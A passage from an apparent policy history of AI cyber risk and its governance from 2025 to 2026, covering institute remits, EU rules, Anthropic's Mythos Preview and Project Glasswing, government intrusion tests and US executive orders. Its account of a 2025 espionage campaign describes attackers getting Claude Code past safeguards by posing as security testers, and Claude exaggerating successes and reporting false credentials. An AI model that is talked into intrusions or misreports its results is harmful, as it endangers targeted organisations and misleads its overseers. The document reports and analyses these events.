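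### The end of the American reporting duty

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. The US AI Safety Institute survived because it tested models by agreement with their developers and did not need the order's powers.

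On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre stayed inside NIST. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and check foreign systems for backdoors (hidden means of access).

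Lutnick also gave CAISI the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The body that measures how well American models can hack therefore also argues abroad against rules for such models, which gives foreign governments some reason to want its results checked independently.

CAISI's position was also insecure, since one commerce secretary had reshaped it by announcement and another could do the same. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would give it a basis in law by requiring the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days.

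### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its own AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*. Much of the plan concerns data centres, energy, exports and the removal of regulation, but it also accepts that the most powerful models might soon create new risks of cyber attack. It gives a reason for testing American models first, which is that the United States leads in AI, so these models will probably show what foreign adversaries could do soon afterwards.

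The plan contained several measures on cybersecurity:

- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about threats to AI systems. It would also advise companies on AI vulnerabilities, and federal agencies would pass on those they knew about.
- CISA would revise its instructions for handling cyber incidents so that they covered AI systems. NIST and CAISI would work with industry to prepare incident response teams for failures of AI.
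- CAISI would test frontier models together with their developers, and examine the risks of using adversaries' AI in American infrastructure.
- Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies would help AI developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees.

The White House set no deadline or budget for these measures, and none required developers to submit models for testing. It acknowledged that many infrastructure owners "operate with limited financial resources", but offered them information and guidance rather than money, so a small water utility could receive better warnings and still lack the staff to install patches.

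The plan also helps explain the American refusal to sign the Paris statement. The White House complained that too many efforts by bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It wanted American diplomats in those bodies to argue for innovation and American values and to counter Chinese influence.

### Britain's institute under its new name

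Britain had renamed its institute almost four months before Lutnick's announcement. Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, introduced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

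Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the department. Other programmes in the department would deal with bias. The institute was to take a leading role in testing models from any source, "open or closed". Testing open models matters for hacking because a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it. Kyle also wrote that future risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control remained part of the British institute's work.

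The government announced no staff numbers or budget with the new name. It added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute already tested models for hacking ability, so the main change to its cyber work was closer cooperation with other parts of government, including the NCSC and the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

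### The dispute over the narrower remits

Critics thought the new names reflected a real loss. Carvao (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that the American one marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competition. CAISI's instructions give this reading some support. A focus on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that testers can already show in a laboratory, and in June 2025, thirteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, loss of control was still largely a prediction. Lutnick's list was only a set of examples, so CAISI could study loss of control, but he did not ask it to in the announcement.

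In Britain, the omissions were mostly social harms. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* points out that "safety" had also covered misinformation spread by chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the military and security uses of frontier models, which have cyber vulnerabilities of their own. Those vulnerabilities are a good reason for a security institute to test the state's own AI systems as well as the products that criminals might use.

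Supporters saw the American change as a continuation of the institute's work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described it as the same "core mission under a new name", with support from both parties. A narrower remit also has practical advantages. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a practice network and give a security agency a result it can act on, but they have no comparable way to settle what counts as biased speech. An institute that tried would also have been an easy target for an administration that described such work as censorship.

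The argument that the change gave the institutes a clearer task is stronger for Britain than for the United States. Kyle moved the work on bias elsewhere but kept loss of control among the risks the British institute studied, so it gained partners and gave up relatively little work relevant to dangerous models. The American centre kept its tests for hacking and weapons, but companies no longer had to report information to officials that they might prefer to withhold.

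### The British forecast to 2027

On 7 May 2025, the NCSC updated its forecast of AI's effect on cyber attacks in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Its analysts use fixed phrases for likelihood, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate percentage range for each phrase. The table applies those ranges to the forecast's main judgements.

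| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Phrase used | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner than before | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| A gap opens between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and many that do not | Almost certain | 95% or more |
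| AI hacking tools reach a wider range of states and other groups | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, become possible | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Up to 5% |

These phrases describe how likely an event is, not how good the evidence is. British intelligence analysts rate the evidence separately, as high, moderate or low confidence, but the NCSC gave no such ratings here. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 25–35% estimate for fully automated attacks came from solid intelligence or from a thin record that one new model could overturn. The agency did warn that "technical surprise is likely". On its scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in three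 or four, which is high for an attack that could disable a hospital.

In its forecast, the NCSC was most confident that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers. That time had already shrunk to days, a problem the PHP case later illustrated. The NCSC expected AI to help defenders too, but unevenly, with poorly secured industrial control systems especially exposed. It thought only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, while most other attackers would adapt commercial or open models.

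### What European law requires

Meanwhile, the EU imposed legal duties on developers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with the heaviest obligations for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and protect the models from theft and tampering.

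The articles containing these duties do not specify how to test for hacking ability. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and offensive cyber capabilities. For the last of these, the developer asks whether its model would make large, sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.

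A signatory writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit and sends the AI Office a report by the time of release. It normally has to involve outside evaluators. After release, it must keep watching for misuse and other problems. It must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within five days of learning that it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

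Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way. The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

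A developer that refused to work with CAISI in this period faced no federal penalty, and CAISI could not delay a release whatever its tests showed. The European rules are stronger on both counts, but as in the United States, the developer still proposes its own limit for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge that limit. Neither the EU nor the United States has set a level of hacking ability at which a company must withhold a model. A legal right to see test results is also of little use without staff who can judge them, and in 2025 the British and American institutes had more experience of running such tests than the Commission did.

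### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts as it found them, and told the authorities and affected organisations. The public learned of the campaign in November from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). No federal rule required the company to publish an account, so it could decide how much to include.

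Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Human operators chose the targets and got Claude to take part by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

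The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools. Claude often exaggerated its successes, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. People had to check its results, which Anthropic called a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Sceptics objected that outsiders had almost nothing to check. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a blog article, notes that security firms normally publish the internet addresses, file signatures and other traces an attacker leaves, so that defenders can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none of these, nor its evidence for attributing the attack to China. The company may have shared more privately with the victims and the authorities, but other possible targets could do little with the public version.

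The 80 to 90 percent figure also calls for caution. Anthropic cited the pace of the requests, often several a second, as proof that Claude was working by itself. That pace rules out a person typing each command, but ordinary scanning programs are just as fast. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude choosing what to examine next are better evidence of independence, though only Anthropic had the records. The company also had a commercial interest in the story, which it used to recommend AI for defence. But the story embarrassed Anthropic too, because the company's safeguards had failed for long enough to let several intrusions succeed.

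If Anthropic's account is right, skilled people were still involved in the important decisions, as the NCSC had expected. But most of the automation came from a commercial product, so governments that wanted to prevent such attacks now had a reason to care how an American company monitored its customers.

On 26 November, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) responded by asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, spoke for the company at the hearing on 17 December. He said the attackers had not broken into Anthropic itself, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

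The opening statements, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), show the limits of what members wanted to do. Andrew Ogles, the Republican who chaired the session, said that oversight was "not about slowing innovation". Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticised Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. He also asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire the following month, and the warning centre proposed in the AI Action Plan would need this kind of sharing.

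### The American strategies of March 2026

The White House released a new national cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) lists the strategy's six pillars, which range from deterring adversaries to training more specialists, and finds precedents for each in earlier policy. The administration wanted to secure the data centres and other technology behind AI, and to put AI security tools on federal networks sooner. It also promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption (quoted in Cyber Daily).

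"Disruption" here means action against an attacker's own systems, and the administration wanted private companies to take part. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had debated for years who would vet these companies, who would approve their targets, and who would pay if something went wrong, without settling these questions. AI agents make them more urgent because an agent that misidentifies an attacker could damage an innocent network before anyone notices.

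The strategy was seven pages long and came without the action plan officials had promised. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, saw a conflict between its ambitions and the administration's deep cuts at CISA. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for technology staff at universities, also pointed to CISA's limited capacity, and added that the strategy gave universities no new legal obligations. AI tools might replace some of the lost labour, but people still have to choose the tools, check their findings and help utilities that cannot fix their own systems.

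Two weeks later, on 20 March, the administration sent Congress its recommendations for an AI law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with frontier models in a single item, which recommends that Congress make sure security agencies have the skills to understand these models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. The item would not require developers to cooperate. The administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal regulator for AI.

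The recommendations on state laws were potentially more consequential. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully. Such a law could threaten California's requirement to publish safety frameworks. It would also stop states from penalising a developer if criminals used its model to attack a hospital, unless Congress made an exception.

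*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the framework as non-binding and says frontier risks are not a major focus. It also suggests that the administration would rather Congress block state rules of this kind than replace them with federal ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the administration was still asking Congress for officials who could understand frontier models.

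## The response to Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. By the company's account, the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. Other developers were making the same improvements, so governments had to expect more models like it.

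### What Anthropic reported

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three cases. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

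These examples varied in danger, and Carlini and colleagues write that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD flaw was found in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's testers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, to build exploits from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way into a program and had a complete exploit by the next morning. The testers were worried most by the model's ability to join such pieces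 into a complete attack, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash of its report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the report's text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had already written it in April, but the hash does not show how serious the flaw is.

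Anthropic said it held the model back so that defenders could repair important software before other companies had similar models, and because it had no safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous uses. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic instead used structured access, in which a developer gives only vetted users access to a powerful model, often in stages. It called the programme Project Glasswing. The 11 other launch members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

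On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, from more than 15 countries. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The programme then had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need comparable tools. In October it moved the members into one level of a three-level scheme to which security professionals can apply.

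Anthropic, a private company, decided who could join, and therefore which suppliers to hospitals and utilities got help first. It had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run this sort of work.

Vetting also failed at least once. In April, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. Adding members helps more defenders but also increases the risk that access will leak.

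### Thousands of flaws and few repairs

In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, mostly in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

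Open-source software was harder to repair. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and its count of serious flaws fell steeply at each stage.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers found to be real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
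| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive before they were checked. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530, or about 1% of all the flaws the model had rated as serious. The Next Web applied the 14% rate to all 10,000 flaws found by partners, but Anthropic gave no repair rate for those.

Anthropic offered some innocent explanations: many reports were recent, maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But the company acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, already swamped with poor AI-written reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses using a public Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

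The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The 90-day period is a reasonable answer to part of this complaint for May, but later figures make that answer less convincing.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity and maintainers had patched 97 of them (6%), according to a copy of its figures posted by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches (12%). The share patched had doubled, but the number of unpatched reports had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

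The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check may be wrong, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. The November figures also include findings by other Claude models. Still, Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though the patch count does not show how many people have installed the patches.

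### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute provided the best early evidence from outside the company. It gave Mythos Preview exercises that required breaking into a practice system and retrieving hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

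Each exercise tests one skill, but an intruder has to combine many, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

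Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the equipment that controls industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt was a poor test of its skill with the industrial ones. A later version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government that tests one version of a model before release can therefore underestimate the version people end up using.

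Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. The AI Security Institute had given the model a way in, nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI soon had a model with similar scores. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in results the institute published on 30 April, which the institute later raised to three. The institute also scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on the expert exercises and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Anthropic had expected defenders to have between six and 18 months before another company released a similar model, according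 to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

The gap between the two models may have been wider than these scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI combined results from several hacking tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation, and that Glasswing members received the later, much stronger one. Even so, much of the ability Anthropic was trying to keep from attackers was available elsewhere within weeks.

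### How fast the ability was growing

To track progress, the institute estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

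The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' time horizon to double. If that rate stays constant, the growth over any period follows from a simple formula:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over two years. The last column applies each rate to a model that starts at 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | Time horizon after 24 months |
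|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 | 8-fold | about 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.1 | about 34-fold | about 9 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | about 17 hours |

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did better than that trend predicted. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

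The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. METR had found a similar figure, 4.2 months, for programming tasks. The newest results are less certain because the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not show the limit of its ability. The institute also limited how much text a model could process on each task, to keep results comparable over the years, which makes recent models look weaker than they are. It had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

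The trend also does not show how likely an attacker is to break into a hospital's network. A model that works four times as long on a practice task does not necessarily break into four times as many defended networks. In a real network, staff may notice the intruder, security software may cut the connection, and a single careless step may end an attack that would have continued in the laboratory. Organisations also change their defences, and the AI Security Institute's measurements do not capture how fast they do so. The institute said it was adding active defences to its test networks.

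### The first government responses

Britain responded publicly within eight days of the announcement. On 15 April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis sent an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *AI cyber threats* that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models could now do some of those criminals' work.

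Ministers recommended the same precautions as for ordinary attacks. They advised boards to use the government's code on managing cyber risk, and companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections, and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. This was sensible, since the British tests had shown Mythos Preview succeeding against weak defences. But the letter created no new duty, so businesses remained free to ignore the advice.

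Businesses also received a less precise version of the institute's finding. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a summary by the technology industry association techUK, says that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. The institute's published estimate was 4.7 months, for the length of certain hacking tasks. Over two years, doubling every four months produces a 64-fold rise, compared with a 34-fold rise at the institute's rate.

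The British communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services a week later, citing both Mythos Preview and the ministers' letter. According to the UK government, Jarvis also asked leading AI companies to help build defences that could automatically find and repair flaws in critical networks, which he called a "generational endeavour".

The NCSC focused on what would happen after AI found these flaws. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems at once, The Record reported. The agency's head, Richard Horne, thought the long-term effect could be good if suppliers used AI to find flaws in their own products (Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*). The low repair rates in open-source projects suggest that patches may arrive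 slowly for software that volunteers maintain.

Early contacts in the United States were private and involved the Treasury as well as the security agencies. On 17 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the government's use of Mythos and the company's security practices. Banks had an interest in the outcome. JPMorganChase was already a Glasswing member, and Anthropic reported in May that a bank in the programme had used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

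The NSA was using Mythos too, even though the US government had blacklisted Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). British agencies had access through the AI Security Institute. Other governments had to rely on public advice unless they were Glasswing members or close partners of one of these agencies.

### Senator Warner's account

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Executive Order 14409 had just made pre-release testing of frontier models voluntary, and the story supported Warner's argument that it should be compulsory.

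The Economist quoted Warner, and social media users soon turned his words into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. In the tests, the government used the model to look for weaknesses in its own networks, and no outsider broke in, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains. The Economist's Shashank Joshi wrote that the quotation should not be taken literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted publishing the quotation without caveats.

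An unnamed US official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Security specialists had further doubts. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams said that few attackers can get onto a classified network, which they must do before exploiting anything there. That is an important limit on outsiders, but it offers less protection against a disloyal employee or an intruder who is already inside.

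Adrian Sanabria said he had seen no evidence of Mythos finding significant flaws without an expert directing it. Anthropic's account of engineers who got a working exploit overnight contradicts this, but the engineers were its own employees and nobody outside the company has checked the account. In the British tests, the model worked through the network by itself once the institute had set the goal and provided access. The NSA had plenty of experts to guide the model on the classified systems, so a quick result there would not show what an amateur could achieve.

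The official's version is safer to believe because it fits the other evidence about Mythos, while Warner's is a second-hand summary of a conversation. Neither account specifies how many systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were, or how much work the people did. Even the limited version was a reason for concern because, as IANS notes, old and custom-built systems of this kind are hard to update. IANS advised organisations to isolate them more strictly while planning replacements.

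### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, six cybersecurity chiefs from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was planning for and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

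The chiefs published no data with this forecast and did not say which expectations the models would exceed, so it will be difficult to judge whether they were right. The British figures support the forecast about models, since the institute was measuring doubling times in months, but don't show when successful attacks would rise. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview eleven weeks earlier, so the chiefs were partly describing a change that had already happened.

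The statement was aimed mainly at boards and senior executives. The chiefs asked them to treat cybersecurity as a business risk, give their security staff enough authority and money, and make sure that protections would work during a real incident. They listed five practical steps:

- Disconnect systems that do not need to be online, and limit access to the rest.
- Install patches faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles.
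- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Restrict who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

The chiefs wrote that these actions "are not new". In April, British ministers had asked boards for much the same, and New Zealand's NCSC had published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) for senior leaders. The June statement added a shared sense of urgency from all five countries and a stronger push to use AI in defence. A security manager who had failed to get money to replace old machines could now show the board a warning signed by the NSA and its allies.

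It set no deadline, offered no money, and gave the volunteers who maintain open-source software no help with their backlog. The chiefs urged organisations to use AI tools but did not offer them access to the strongest models. Their own agencies could not count on that access either. In the same week, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 because the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

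## The United States tries voluntary testing and an export ban, May 2026 onward

On 2 June 2026, three weeks before the Five Eyes statement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to let the government examine their strongest models early. Ten days later, his administration banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models.

### The order Trump did not sign

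American officials were already testing some models before release. Anthropic had worked with government evaluators for nearly two years. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their new models too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

After Mythos Preview, the White House wanted a more formal system. By 20 May it had a draft executive order, which Axios expected Trump to sign within days. AI executives were invited to an Oval Office ceremony on 21 May, but the White House abruptly cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar". Sacks reportedly dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker"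 that would threaten the American lead over China.

The version he signed 12 days later was nearly identical to the draft, but it reduced how long developers could give the government access to a model before other users got it, from up to 90 days to up to 30. Sacks won the shorter period and helped keep the scheme voluntary when others wanted compulsory tests, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Both versions ruled out licensing, although some officials had earlier talked in public about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines.

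At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete would grow by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A developer that waited 90 days could lose much of its lead over competitors, but agencies would have had three times as long to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

### What Executive Order 14409 contains

The order mostly gives instructions to federal agencies, with deadlines of 30 days (2 July) or 60 days (1 August). These are the main ones in the White House text:

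- CISA had 30 days to issue binding instructions for defending civilian federal systems. It also had to help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get AI security tools.
- The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches were most urgent.
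- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The same three agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

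The order also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It provided no new money.

President Biden's order used a public threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so developers could work out whether they had to report. Trump's order relies on a secret test, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. However, a test of hacking ability can identify a small, specialised model that would have fallen below Biden's threshold. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on the test.

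A White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the test as one against which "industry may assess their models". The order itself offers developers less, since officials share the assessments only "as appropriate".

The scheme is also only partly voluntary. A developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, so its effect depends on how customers and officials treat it. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers take part, the others will face pressure to join.

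Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and thought officials could use it to extend their control over AI. The order's text supports Sanders, since it doesn't require developers to do anything. Events soon gave some support to Thierer's prediction about how officials would behave.

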